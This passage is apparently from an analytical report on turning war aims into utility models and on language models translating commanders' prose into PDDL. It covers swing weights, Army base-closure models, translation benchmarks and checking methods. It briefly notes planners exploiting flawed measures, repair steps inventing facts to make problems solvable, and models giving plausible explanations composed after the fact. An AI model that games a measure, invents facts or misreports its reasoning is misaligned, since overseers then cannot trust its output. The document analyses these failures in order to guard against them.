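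The error can reverse a decision. If an analyst gives quality and length equal weight and uses the natural answers, with lengths up to 50 years, one year in perfect health scores 0.57 and 25 years at a quality of 0.4 score 0.48, although the 25 years are worth twice as much by the patient's own formula. The quality and duration of a peace could combine in the same way.

### Attitudes to risk

A value function ranks outcomes that are certain. To rank plans with uncertain outcomes, a planner needs a utility function, which also represents the decision maker's attitude to risk. The planner then chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

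An analyst can find the utilities by asking about simple gambles. Suppose a plan has an even chance of causing no deaths or 5,000. The analyst asks how many certain deaths would be just as bad. An official who cares only about the average says 2,500. One who dreads the worst case may say 3,000, and the analyst then gives 3,000 deaths a utility of 0.5, halfway between the utilities of no deaths and 5,000. This second official would prefer a plan certain to kill 2,800 people to the gamble, although it kills 300 more people on average.

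Adding utilities across objectives requires a stronger condition than adding values. Suppose gamble A leads with equal chance to a short war with few casualties or a long one with many, and gamble B to a short war with many casualties or a long one with few. Both give the same chance of a long war and the same chance of many casualties, so an additive utility function must rate them equal. A president who fears above all a war that is both long and bloody prefers B. Analysts can represent this by adding a term for the product of the two utilities:

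*u* = 0.6*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂ − 0.2*u*₁*u*₂

If the good result on each objective is scored 1 and the bad result 0, A has an expected utility of 0.5 and B has 0.6. The extra term requires asking the president one more question.

### Swing weights

The most common error in these models concerns the weights. Suppose a staff has two plans:

| | Duration | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 30 days | 10,000 |
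| Plan 2 | 40 days | 500 |

The general considers speed somewhat more important than lives in this campaign, and rates them 0.6 and 0.4. Plan 1 is best on speed and worst on lives, so it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Plan 2 scores 0.4, and the staff recommends plan 1.

The general has just accepted 9,500 more casualties to save ten days, probably without meaning to, because the question was about speed and lives in general rather than these ten days and these 9,500 people. A swing weight is the value of moving from the worst to the best result in the range at stake. To find it, the analyst describes a plan that takes 40 days and causes 10,000 casualties, then asks the general whether it would be worth more to cut the time to 30 days or the casualties to 500. If the general picks the casualties, that swing gets 100 points. If saving the ten days is worth about a ninth as much, that swing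 gets 11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.1 for speed and 0.9 for lives, so plan 2 wins by 0.9 to 0.1.

Weights like these imply a value trade-off, which *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines as how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for doing less well on another. If value rises evenly along each scale, the importance weights make a day worth 1,425 casualties, and the swing weights make it worth about 106. The plans tie when a day is worth 950 casualties. A general who saw the figure of 1,425 would probably recognize it as a mistake.

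The same general should give different weights when the range changes. If plan 2 cost 9,500 casualties instead of 500, the slower plan would save only 500. At 106 casualties a day, the ten days would then be worth more than the lives, the swing weights would be 0.68 for speed and 0.32 for lives, and plan 1 would be right. Fixed importance weights can't adapt in this way, which leads to strange results. Suppose someone adds a plan 3 that takes 90 days and costs 400 casualties:

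| | Importance weights, plans 1 and 2 only | Importance weights, all three plans | Swing weights, all three plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Plan 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Plan 3 | | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With importance weights, plan 2 ranks above plan 1 only because a third plan has widened the range of times. A program that generates thousands of plans changes the ranges constantly, so an encoder should store how many casualties a day is worth and recalculate the weights whenever a range changes.

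People find it hard to account for both importance and range when they set weights. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that when people set weights by rating importance directly, the weights did not change with the range at stake, although in theory they should. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, point out that importance weights have no mathematical definition. Their students at West Point said they understood swing weights and then went back to rating importance. Parnell and Trainor therefore designed a matrix with importance along the top and the range of variation down the side. An analyst places every measure in a cell, and a measure high on both must get more weight than any other. Something vital can still deserve little weight. Every army base needs clean water, for example, but it doesn't help anyone choose between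 bases that all have it.

### Foundations 2025

In the mid-1990s, the chief of staff of the US Air Force asked for a study of the capabilities the country would need to dominate air and space in 2025. More than 200 military experts worked on it for over a year. *Foundations 2025* (Parnell, Conley and colleagues, 1998) describes the value model used to rank the study's ideas for future systems.

*An Operational Analysis for Air Force 2025* (Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl, 1996) describes how its analysts first looked for a value model in existing guidance. They found that the president's National Security Strategy gave a high-level view but was too vague to build on. The tasks in the National Military Strategy overlapped too much, and other documents didn't extend far enough into the future. This was one of the few recorded attempts to turn published US strategy into a value function, and it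 failed at the first step. The failure doesn't prove that such documents contain no usable values, because the analysts wanted a list of air and space capabilities, which a national strategy isn't meant to supply.

The analysts built their own model from the bottom up, by grouping 109 things that the study's writing teams said future forces would have to do. The hierarchy has one objective, to achieve air and space dominance, with three functions below it (awareness, reach and power). Below those are eight tasks, 29 subtasks and 134 qualities, such as the accuracy with which a system identifies a target. Each quality has a measure and a curve that converts performance into points. A quality's share of the total is the product of the weights on its branch, so a quality weighted 0.45, under a task weighted 0.70 and a function weighted 0.50, counts for about 0.16.

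A team of technical and operational experts scored 43 systems by consensus, without seeing the curves that would convert their ratings into points. The highest scorers included a global information system, a surveillance network, an uncrewed combat aircraft and a "sanctuary base," which the analysts thought might not be feasible even after 2025. The analysts repeated the ranking for six imagined futures with two sets of weights, one averaged from the students on the writing teams and one from the team that had invented the futures. The top 11 systems under the students' weights were all in the top 14 under the futures team's weights. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no reasonable change of weights would affect the ranking.

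The structure of the model probably mattered more than the weights. A system gets zero for every quality that doesn't apply to it, so one that does many things fairly well outscores one that does a single thing superbly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a complex system always outscores its components. Adding scores is also doubtful for some qualities, since a perfectly accurate missile gets full points for precision even if its range is too short to reach any target.

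The report describes the weights as the "relative importance" of functions and tasks, which could lead readers into the mistake Parnell later argued against. This model also started the argument between Smith and Dyer, because the 1998 paper mentions only "standard decision analysis techniques" and doesn't discuss the assumptions behind them.

### The Army's ranking of its bases

In 2001, Congress ordered a new round of base closures for 2005, with military value as the main criterion. The Army had to assess about 100 installations, and the law required it to use the same model for all of them. Parnell and Trainor describe a hierarchy of six capabilities and 15 sub-capabilities, from training land and ammunition storage to the cost of living for soldiers' families. According to the Department of the Army (2005), the model used 40 attributes to rank 97 installations. The weights came from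 the swing weight matrix, and three analysts with doctorates needed several hours just to define its rows and columns.

After the ranking, a second model selected the set of bases that would meet the Army's needs. It kept some low-ranked bases because no other base could do their job, and dropped some higher-ranked ones as surplus. A third model searched for the combination of moves and closures that added the most value within a budget, which is ends, ways and means expressed as an optimization problem. Senior officials then adjusted the results using their military judgment.

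The Army also recognized that its model would fail for its more than 4,000 reserve facilities. Most lacked the training land and ranges that raised a facility's score, so they would all have scored badly and nearly alike. The Army therefore assessed them separately.

*Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure* (Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell, 2006) describes how to build a single scale for attributes that depend on each other, the same kind of repair that the directive's purposes need. It also reports that the independent commission reviewing the closures accepted 95 percent of the Army's recommendations, which the Army expected to save $1.5 billion a year. The acceptance rate shows that the Army could defend its choices in a bitter political contest, where every closure takes jobs from some district. It doesn't show that the weights were right, since the commission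 judged the final recommendations, after the adjustments. The Army kept using the model, and *Defense Infrastructure* (2013), by Congress's auditors at GAO, covers its use in deciding which brigades to disband.

### The staff decision matrix

Military staffs already compare courses of action with a simpler method related to these models. They choose a few criteria, such as speed, casualties and simplicity, and give each a weight. They then rank the courses of action on each criterion, multiply each rank by the criterion's weight and add up the results. In a common version, first place counts as 1, so the lowest total wins.

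Suppose a staff weights speed 3 and casualties 2. In the example above, plan 1 ranks first on speed and second on casualties, for a total of 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7. Plan 2 gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, so plan 1 wins with the lower total. It would win by the same margin if it caused 501 casualties and plan 2 caused 500, because ranking discards the size of every difference. Army manuals warn staffs not to draw conclusions from arithmetic with subjective weights, and suggest comparing the plans criterion by criterion. Jackson and colleagues considered a simple comparison matrix for the Air Force study but rejected it because it wouldn't distinguish well enough among so many systems.

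| | Staff decision matrix | Army base model | Foundations 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options compared | A few courses of action | 97 installations | 43 future systems |
| Measures | A handful of criteria | 40 attributes | 134 qualities |
| Scores | Often ranks | Curves for each attribute | Curves for each quality |
| Weights | Importance | Importance and range | Described as importance |
| Time needed | Hours | Years | More than a year |

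A staff under time pressure can't build 40 curves, but it can remove the worst errors in minutes by replacing the ranks with actual days and casualties and asking one swing question for each criterion.

### From bases to war aims

The two large models ranked things that the armed forces own or might buy. Surveyors can measure a base's training land before anyone decides whether to close the base, but planners can only estimate how stable the Gulf will be five years after a war that hasn't ended. Even for purchases, the link to war is weak. Schuh (2026), an Air Force major, complains in *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects* that the Pentagon still divides its money each year without a consistent way to compare what competing investments would be worth in a campaign.

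A model of war aims would have the same form. On 27 February 1991, Bush could have halted the war, pursued the Republican Guard for a few more days or sent the army to Baghdad. These invented scores run from 0 for the worst of the three options to 100 for the best:

| | American lives | Gulf security | Coalition unity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pursue the Guard | 80 | 60 | 70 |
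| Advance on Baghdad | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Nearly everything in the table is a forecast. Anyone who believed that a stable Gulf needed a strong Iraq would have given Baghdad the lowest score for security instead of the highest. No set of weights can settle that dispute, because weights express how much each end matters and the dispute is about what would happen. Coalition unity may also be just a means to security, in which case the model counts part of its value twice.

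### Prices leaders refuse to name

Many people find it repugnant to state how many casualties a day is worth, and newspapers would publish the number if a president did. Decision analysts reply that refusing doesn't avoid the trade-off, because any choice between the plans implies that a day is worth either more than 950 casualties (plan 1) or less (plan 2). The leader also doesn't have to give an exact figure, only to say whether ending the war a day sooner would justify another 950 casualties, which most people can answer at once.

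This reply is convincing for a choice between two plans, but weaker for a machine planner. A program that compares thousands of plans will also face trade-offs at 50 casualties a day and at 200, and it will settle them without the leader seeing them. It will then be applying a trade-off rate that someone gave for one case to cases nobody had in mind.

A staff can postpone stating a trade-off by having the program discard only the plans that are worse than another plan on every objective. A plan that takes 45 days and causes 600 casualties is worse than plan 2 in both respects, so no trade-off between time and casualties could justify it. The leader then chooses among the remaining plans. With two objectives, there may be only a few left, but with six there may be hundreds, and someone would again have to state a trade-off to shorten the list.

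### Absolute limits

In an additive model, a plan can make up for failing one objective by scoring well on others. Suppose an encoder treats the directive's restriction to conventional forces as an objective with a weight of 0.3. A nuclear plan that is perfect in all other respects scores 0.7. A conventional plan that gets half of the remaining points scores 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the planner selects the nuclear plan.

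Analysts answer that such limits belong outside the sum, as constraints that a plan must meet before anyone scores it. The Army's base study used "design constraints" to set the minimum that the remaining bases had to provide. Staffs likewise reject infeasible or unacceptable courses of action before putting the others in a matrix.

That works for limits on what a force does, because the planner controls its own actions and can leave nuclear weapons out of the list. Limits on outcomes are harder because no plan for a war can guarantee that fewer than 1,000 soldiers will die. The encoder has to write something like "at most a 5 percent chance of more than 1,000 deaths," and the 5 percent is a trade-off between lives and everything else, though a less conspicuous one than a weight.

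### Several principals and favored answers

Governments and coalitions have more than one person whose values count. Suppose three officials give different swing weights to the options of 27 February:

| | Lives | Security | Unity | Halt | Pursue the Guard | Baghdad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **80** | 73 | 20 |
| Official B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 40 | **66** | 60 |
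| Official C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 20 | 63 | **80** |
| Average weights | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 47 | **67** | 53 |

Parnell and Trainor describe a procedure for such groups. Each person spreads 100 points over the measures, those with unusual answers explain them, and the group votes again until it agrees on an order. Then everyone assigns points once more, keeping to that order, and the analyst averages the results. If disagreements remain, the analyst tests whether they affect the decision. Parnell and Trainor report that they often don't.

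Here, each official's weights put a different option first. Averaging puts pursuit first, which every official ranks first or second and could plausibly accept as a compromise. But the average alone is a weak reason to choose it. Each official's scale runs from that person's own worst outcome to their own best, so official C's loss of 17 points isn't necessarily greater than official A's loss of 7. An official who expects averaging also has a reason to exaggerate. In a coalition, the members are governments that can leave, so a staff learns more by running the model once for each member and looking for a plan that none of them would quit over.

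Someone who already favors one option can also adjust the weights until that option ranks first. If lives and unity get equal weights, pursuit is best when the weight on security is between about 0.29 and 0.65. An official who wanted to halt would only need to argue for a weight of 0.25, which sounds reasonable. A subtler way to favor an option is to split an objective it does well on into several parts, because people tend to give the parts more weight in total than they gave the whole.

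Analysts have some defenses against this. In the Air Force study, the people who scored the systems couldn't see the curves. The Army had to use certified data, and its auditors checked the process. Parnell and Trainor designed their matrix partly to record the reason for each weight, so that a senior reviewer could challenge it. A further defense would be to fix the weights before anyone sees the plans, as Keeney's order implies.

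However, a strict version of that rule would also prevent honest learning. If Lindblom is right that officials discover what they want by comparing actual policies, some will see which policy their weights favor and realize they misjudged the weights. The general who first rated speed at 0.6 was right to change the figure. A staff can allow such changes if it keeps the old weights on file, records who changed them and why, and reruns the planner on every option. It can also report the range of weights over which its recommendation holds. An official who reads that pursuit is best for any security weight from 0.29 to 0.65 can see whether the dispute over weights matters and how far the weight would have to move to change the recommendation.

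## Translating prose by machine and checking the result

People write goals, limits and trade-off rates as sentences, which a planner can't use until they are translated. An encoder can translate a text by hand, clause by clause, but researchers have tried for about two decades to automate the work. They first restricted the language in which officers write orders, and later had programs read ordinary prose. One experiment also recorded what each writer meant, so its results show how much of that meaning a reader recovers.

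### Languages for orders and intent

Battle Management Language (BML) is a formal language for military orders and reports. Its designers wanted a headquarters to be able to send the same order to a unit, a simulation or a robot without anyone retyping it. Hieb and Schade (2007) explain that such orders must be unambiguous, so that a program can process them, and expressive enough to convey a commander's goals and concept of operations. They proposed a grammar for command intent because standard data fields alone couldn't express enough.

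An order in this style answers the questions who, what, where, when and why. As an illustration in simplified syntax, a bombing task from the campaign against Iraq's supply lines might look like this:

```
task-7   destroy bridge-4
  from   air-headquarters
  to     squadron-2
  start  17-Jan-0300
  why    enable task-12     ; cut the army's supplies
```

PDDL has no slot for purpose. The purpose in the last line lets a program follow the link from task 7 to task 12 and cancel the raid if the army's supplies have already stopped. But a purpose slot holds only a label. A commander could write "enable stability" there, and the order would be grammatical even if nobody had decided what stability means.

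Gustavsson and Hieb's *The Operations Intent and Effects Model* tied orders and intent to a chain of events so that programs could do more of the work of command. In Gustavsson's *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML* (2009), a decision maker perceives the initial state and writes an order. The order describes actions, which cause effects, which produce the end state. Apart from the decision maker, these are the elements of a classical planning problem. *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (2009), by Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, offered the model to two standards projects, with a grammar for effects, command intent and "expressives." Expressives describe the commander's style, such as a willingness to take risks, which a planner would need as a utility function. Pullen's *C-BML History and Standards* traces the coalition version of BML from early DARPA work through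 two NATO research groups to published standards for connecting command systems with simulations.

Under all these schemes, the officer who writes the order still translates it, by choosing terms from a fixed vocabulary. That takes longer than writing prose, but the officer sees each choice while making it.

Some people still want to build intent into software. *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion essay in Breaking Defense by two scholars at the US National Defense University, argues that human approval of a strike comes too late to control an autonomous system. It proposes that developers encode commander's intent beforehand as constraints and weighting functions. It doesn't describe how anyone would check that the weights match what the commander meant.

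### What readers recovered from Risk strategies

In the board game Risk, players place troops on a map and fight over territory. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022) used the game for an experiment in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*. Every writer also had to record the right answer, which would make the experiment hard to run in a real headquarters.

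The 230 players saw where two opponents had put their troops and then placed 14 of their own. Each player rated six goals, such as "maximize battles," from −100 to 100, chose three to eight constraints, such as having no troops on the red continent, and described the strategy in prose, averaging about 100 words. The players produced 1,053 strategies, along with the goals and constraints behind them.

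The researchers set 30 strategies aside for testing. They asked 114 new participants to read three each and reconstruct the goals and constraints. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the same instructions and worked example. They also trained a small language model on the remaining strategies.

| | Goals recovered, of 6 | Constraints recovered, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
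| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |

Language models have improved enormously since GPT-3.5, so its row is a poor guide to what a current model would recover. The trained model's lead over human readers is less surprising given that it had learned from about 1,000 examples how these players used the scale, while the readers had seen only one example.

All three did worse on goals than on constraints. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players had no common understanding of the goal scale. One player in their materials "wasn't too keen on getting involved in battles," which could mean −30 or −90. A constraint names a continent or a number of troops, so it is usually clear from the text. A reader also had to score all six goals, including any that the player hadn't mentioned.

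Part of the gap probably comes from the scoring. The researchers divided the goal scale into five bands, so ratings of 59 and 61 counted as different answers, and random guessing would get 1.2 of the six goals right on average. Players chose an average of 5.62 constraints and left the other slots blank. If a correctly predicted blank counted as a success, as it does in the paper's explanation of the training method, a reader who chose no constraints would have scored about 2.4. Human readers earned about 14 percent of the points available above these baselines on goals and 34 percent on constraints, so goals were still harder.

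A similar loss is likely with the 1991 directive. Almost any reader would recover the restriction to conventional forces as a constraint. But the directive doesn't state how strong the preference for minimizing casualties is, so five encoders could give it five different weights. A rate from a swing question, such as casualties per day, would leave them less room to disagree than a rating of 70.

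Real guidance would probably be harder to translate than these texts. The players described their strategies after filling in the goals and constraints, and the researchers encouraged them to refer to both. The researchers also edited some answers to make the prose match the recorded intent. The directive Bush signed was not produced this way. However, the readers were paid strangers with a short tutorial, and officers who had served with the writer might have recovered more of the intent.

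### A back-brief for platoon commanders

In *How a machine can understand the command intent* (Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues, 2025), soldiers wrote the prose to be translated. A program that tests many courses of action in a simulated battle has to score them against the commander's intent, which somebody normally has to program by hand. Schadd and colleagues built a tool that extracts the intent from free text, shows the commander a picture of what it extracted, and turns the result into a measure of effectiveness that a computer can calculate.

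The picture serves as a back-brief, the military practice in which subordinates explain an order back to the person who gave it. Platoon commanders from the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade who tried the tool appreciated the feedback and were pleasantly surprised by how much it interpreted correctly.

Their reaction suggests that commanders would be willing to use a back-brief. It is weaker evidence that the translation was correct, because people who expect little from a program are easily surprised, and a commander may not notice what a picture omits. The measure of effectiveness needs its own check, since a program that searches for high scores will exploit any flaws in the measure.

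### From game testers' goals to PDDL

Current language models can write PDDL. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six of them in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, using work that their company, Filuta AI, does for video game developers. A tester writes what should happen in a game, and a planner finds a way to make it happen. Employees wrote the goals, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL or seen the formal model of the game.

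The test had 90 goals, half of which the formal model of the game couldn't express. "Build a Radar and a Silo as player 1" is easy to translate, but "Destroy enemy's base within 30 minutes" can't be translated because the model has no clock. The correct response to such a goal was to refuse and explain why.

| Model | Correct | Translated an inexpressible goal, of 45 | Refused an expressible goal, of 45 |
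|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 93% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 4 | 2 |

The scores of the six models, all from 2025, differ by only a few goals, too few to rank the models reliably. All six did far better than GPT-3.5 did on Risk, but the tasks differ. Most of the game goals name objects and conditions that are either true or false, which makes them more like the Risk constraints than the Risk goals.

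An expert reviewed any translation of an expressible goal that didn't match a reference answer exactly. For the inexpressible goals, the researchers checked only that the model refused. A model that refused for the wrong reason got full credit, although a staff would need the right reason to ask the author a sensible question.

Refusals also depended on the prompt. With an earlier version, the models often produced a formula for a goal that had none. Balyo and colleagues reduced the problem by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, such as ambiguity or a missing fact in the model. An encoder should do the same with political guidance, where the problem would be larger. In the test, GPT-4.1 translated 43 expressible goals and 4 inexpressible ones, so about one formula in 12 had no basis. Suppose that only ten of every 100 clauses in a directive were expressible and the error rates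 stayed the same. GPT-4.1 would produce about 10 justified formulas and 8 unjustified ones, so nearly half of the specification would be invented, even though the model scored 92 percent in the test.

Some of the goals that the test counts as translatable also lose part of their meaning in translation. One is "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible." The prompt calls for only a goal clause, which can require 40,000 resources but cannot express haste, so an answer that ignored "as fast as possible" could count as correct. In another, the tester asks for a rocket launcher, a radar and several other things, but then describes the aim as making sure that player 1 has built a pulse tank, a mismatch that a colleague would have asked the tester about.

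### Translations that solve the wrong problem

Programmers usually test generated code by running it. A translation can be tested in a similar way, by giving it to a planner and seeing whether the planner finds a plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this test misses.

In their pipeline, a language model receives a prose description and a list of possible actions, and writes the objects, the initial state, the goal and any quantity to minimize. The pipeline accepts the translation if it parses, uses the vocabulary correctly, has a solution that an independent program confirms, and passes review by a second language model. Otherwise, the first model gets the error messages and tries again, up to three attempts in all. Afterwards, the researchers compared the result with a reference file that the pipeline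 had no access to.

They compared the two files in two ways. One checks whether the files have the same content after renaming objects. The other checks whether they mean the same thing, but the software for this exists only for a few simple types of problem, such as those in the Planetarium benchmark. PDDL 2.1, a later version of the language, adds time and numbers. All the PDDL 2.1 problems in the study also specified something to optimize.

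| Problems and model | Accepted by the pipeline | Same meaning as the reference | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Planetarium, GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Planetarium, Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| PDDL 2.1, GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | Not tested | 0% |
| PDDL 2.1, GPT-5.5 | 98% | Not tested | 7% |
| PDDL 2.1, Claude Opus 4.7 | 93% | Not tested | 25% |

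A correct translation can differ from the reference, because one task can have several correct encodings. On the Planetarium problems, every translation by Opus 4.7 had the right meaning, yet almost a quarter differed in content from the reference. The 7 percent for GPT-5.5 therefore doesn't mean that 93 percent of its translations were wrong, and the true error rate on the PDDL 2.1 problems is unknown. Acceptance by the pipeline is poor evidence of accuracy. The pipeline accepted GPT-4.1-mini's translations for half of the Planetarium problems, but the model got the meaning right for about a quarter of the problems.

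One accepted translation omitted part of the task. The prose instructions were for a robotic rover to take a soil sample, send the data to its lander, "and minimize the recharge counter." The translation set the counter to zero at the start and made the soil data the goal, but included no instruction to keep recharges low. It still parsed, a planner solved it, and the critic approved it. A directive that asks commanders to minimize casualties could lose that clause in the same way, and the planner would still report success.

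The critic was little help. When Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as expected by chance. It had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The critic was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had written the translations, and a stronger one would probably do better.

Repeated repair can make a translation less faithful to the original text. The prompt for later attempts specifies a problem that is "solvable by a planner," but some accurate descriptions have no solution. A coalition with too little fuel for any of its plans needs to know that. A translator told to produce a solvable problem could add fuel that doesn't exist or drop the aim that requires it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a translated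 delivery problem that lacks a connection between two places. The planner finds no route, and the repair step adds the connection. This is correct if the original text mentions the connection, but otherwise the program has invented it. In one group of problems, repair reduced the share of GPT-4.1-mini's translations that matched the reference from 67 to 57 percent.

### Planning directly from prose

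A language model can also skip the formal version and write a plan straight from the directive. One advantage is that prose contains hints that a goal condition leaves out. For example, a model told to get unit Alpha to a bridge probably won't propose blowing up the bridge.

Jiang and colleagues compared direct planning with translation. Six large models wrote plans directly from prose descriptions, while a much smaller model, trained to translate the descriptions into PDDL, supplied the input for a search program that did the planning. On delivery problems, the large models succeeded in 22 to 57 percent of cases, and the small model with the search program succeeded in 78 percent. On air travel problems, the best large model nearly matched the small model with the search program, at 98.9 percent against 99.0 percent.

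Jiang and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven. Only their system had a search program, and they had trained it on similar delivery and travel problems. Their usual definition of planner success counts any specification for which the planner finds a plan, so using it here would count a solvable translation of the wrong task as a success.

The comparison is also more about search than interpretation, since the goal in each description is explicit. Skill at search doesn't determine what Bush meant by the stability of the Gulf. A model that plans from his text has to interpret "stability" somehow, and the plan may not show which interpretation it used. For instance, a plan to destroy half of the Iraqi army could fit whether stability means a weak Iraq or one that holds together. The staff could ask the model how it interpreted the word, but the answer might be a plausible explanation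 composed afterwards.

Balyo and colleagues note that a model can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at its least random setting. Rewording the prompt can change the answer too, but these benchmarks provide little evidence about this. Jiang and colleagues generated their descriptions from fixed templates, without paraphrasing. The game testers' goals include four slightly different wordings of a request for the same arrangement of parked cars, but the study doesn't report whether the models translated all four alike.

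When a model plans directly from prose, its interpretation of the directive stays hidden unless someone asks for it first. A staff can have the model list the conditions it infers from the directive, correct the list with the directive's author, and only then ask for a plan. The staff can check the plan against these conditions, so they are useful even if the model plans in prose and no search program uses them.

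### Checking a translation

The checks in Rosa's pipeline are worth running because they are automatic and catch careless errors. The remaining checks compare the specification with what its author meant, and a staff can do much of that work before involving the author.

The check can start with a table that pairs every clause of the source with its formal counterpart, or with a reason why it has none. In the rover problem, the table would have had a blank beside the words about the recharge counter, and people notice a blank in a table more easily than a missing line in a file.

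Next, someone who hasn't read the directive should write the back-brief, using only the specification. If the writer has read Bush's text, the back-brief will say that the coalition seeks "the security and stability of the Persian Gulf," and Bush will agree because the words are his own. Someone who has seen only the formal version might write that the coalition will be satisfied if no Gulf state invades another for five years, whatever happens inside those states, and Bush could object to that.

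Two people, or two different models, should also encode the text without consulting each other. Comparing their files line by line would produce many harmless differences, as the Opus 4.7 results show. It is better to let the planner look for a disagreement that matters. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two goal conditions, the staff gives the planner the goal

*E*₁ ∧ ¬*E*₂

and then the reverse, ¬*E*₁ ∧ *E*₂. Any plan it finds leads to an outcome that one encoder would call success and the other failure. With the border test as *E*₁ and the bloodshed test as *E*₂, it might find a future with a massacre inside Iraq. If an exhaustive search finds no plan in either direction, the two conditions agree on every outcome the model can reach.

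Agreement is weaker evidence if the encoders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each drops a given clause one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both drop it one time in 100. If half of each encoder's errors come from a shared habit, such as ignoring anything after the word "minimize," both drop it about five times in 100. A staff that uses a language model for one encoding should therefore have a person, or at least a different company's model, do the other.

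Paraphrase tests show how much the translation depends on wording. The staff writes the aim in several ways, translates each version and runs the same search for disagreements. The stability clauses in the White House directives of August 1990 and January 1991 differ slightly and can serve as one pair. If the two translations differ, the author has to choose between them. If they agree, the translation is stable but may still be wrong, because a translator that always drops preferences will drop them from both versions.

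A person should read the paraphrases first. Tambwekar and colleagues used a program to reword some of their training texts, and it turned "Why would I care about battling" into "I don't know why I care about fighting." The original writer is indifferent to battle, but the paraphrase seems to say the opposite.

The last check needs the author, who accepts or rejects specific outcomes without seeing any formulas. Suppose a draft encoding of the 1991 directive requires Iraqi soldiers to be out of Kuwait, its government to be back, and the border test to hold. If the oil fields burn, it also requires new leaders in Iraq. A staff could have shown Bush these cases:

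| Outcome | Verdict of the draft | If Bush disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq withdraws after Kuwait cedes an island to it | Success | The draft has lost "unconditional" |
| Iraq withdraws, the oil fields burn and Saddam stays in power | Failure | The trigger should ask the president and leave the goal alone |
| No state invades another, but Iraq kills thousands of rebels | Success | Stability includes order inside Iraq |
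| A 30-day war with 10,000 casualties, or a 40-day war with 500 | Equally good | The draft has lost the preference for fewer casualties |

The last row is a pair because a single outcome can't reveal a preference. The second row is what happened in February 1991.

The staff should test the draft on outcomes where the two encodings or the paraphrases disagreed, and on others that only just pass or fail. Outcomes picked at random are a poor test, because a draft that misjudges 1 percent of possible outcomes will still judge 20 random ones correctly 82 percent of the time. A president could judge ten disputed or borderline outcomes in a few minutes. If his answers contradict the directive or each other, the staff has to ask which he wants to change and record the reason.

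Researchers could test whether these checks are worth the effort by repeating the Risk experiment with officers. Each officer would write an intent and record the goals behind it. Two groups of encoders would then try to recover those goals, one using only the text and the other also using a back-brief and test outcomes.

A search for disagreements can only cover facts in the planner's model. If nobody had included helicopters, comparing encodings would never have led anyone to ask about grounding them. Some of the cases should therefore come from people who know the region and haven't seen the model. When one of them describes an outcome the model can't represent, the staff has found a fact to add.

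## Generating courses of action, from the 1990s to language models

A program that has a goal, a list of actions and a way to compare results can generate courses of action (COAs). Researchers have built such programs for Western armed forces since about 1990, and several did well against human staffs. In almost every public test, people had set the mission and the scoring method beforehand. There is little public evidence of a program deriving the mission from a government's political aims.

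### The DARPA and Rome Laboratory planning initiative

Around 1990, DARPA and Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research center in New York State, began a joint initiative to bring AI planning and scheduling into military use. Its first success was the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which American planners used during the build-up to the Gulf War to move units from Germany to Saudi Arabia. Officers first turned President Bush's aims for the Gulf into a timetable, and planners gave DART a list of what had to move, from where and by what date. DART simulated the movement, found where ships or aircraft would run short, and let the planners change the schedule and try again. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI, though this was the agency's assessment of its own work.

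A second product, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning (SOCAP), wrote the plans themselves. The research institute SRI built it on SIPE-2, a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones much as an HTN planner does. Officers entered the threats, the available forces and the goals, and SOCAP expanded the goals into military operations and the deployments they required. SRI demonstrated it to military planners in the early 1990s. Hayes and Schlabach (1998), in *FOX-GA*, point out that their own program, unlike SOCAP, also assesses how its plans would fare against an expected enemy. Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, considered SIPE-2 for a tool of their own but decided against it because it had only a loose connection to a scheduling program and no built-in reasoning about the enemy.

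### FOX-GA

FOX-GA, the program that Hayes and Schlabach describe, planned an attack by a mechanized infantry brigade on an enemy battalion. It stored each COA as a string of 36 bits, which encoded choices such as how to spread the units over the available routes and when to use the reserve. About 45 billion of these strings described valid plans. To search them, the program used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

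1. Create a set of random plans.
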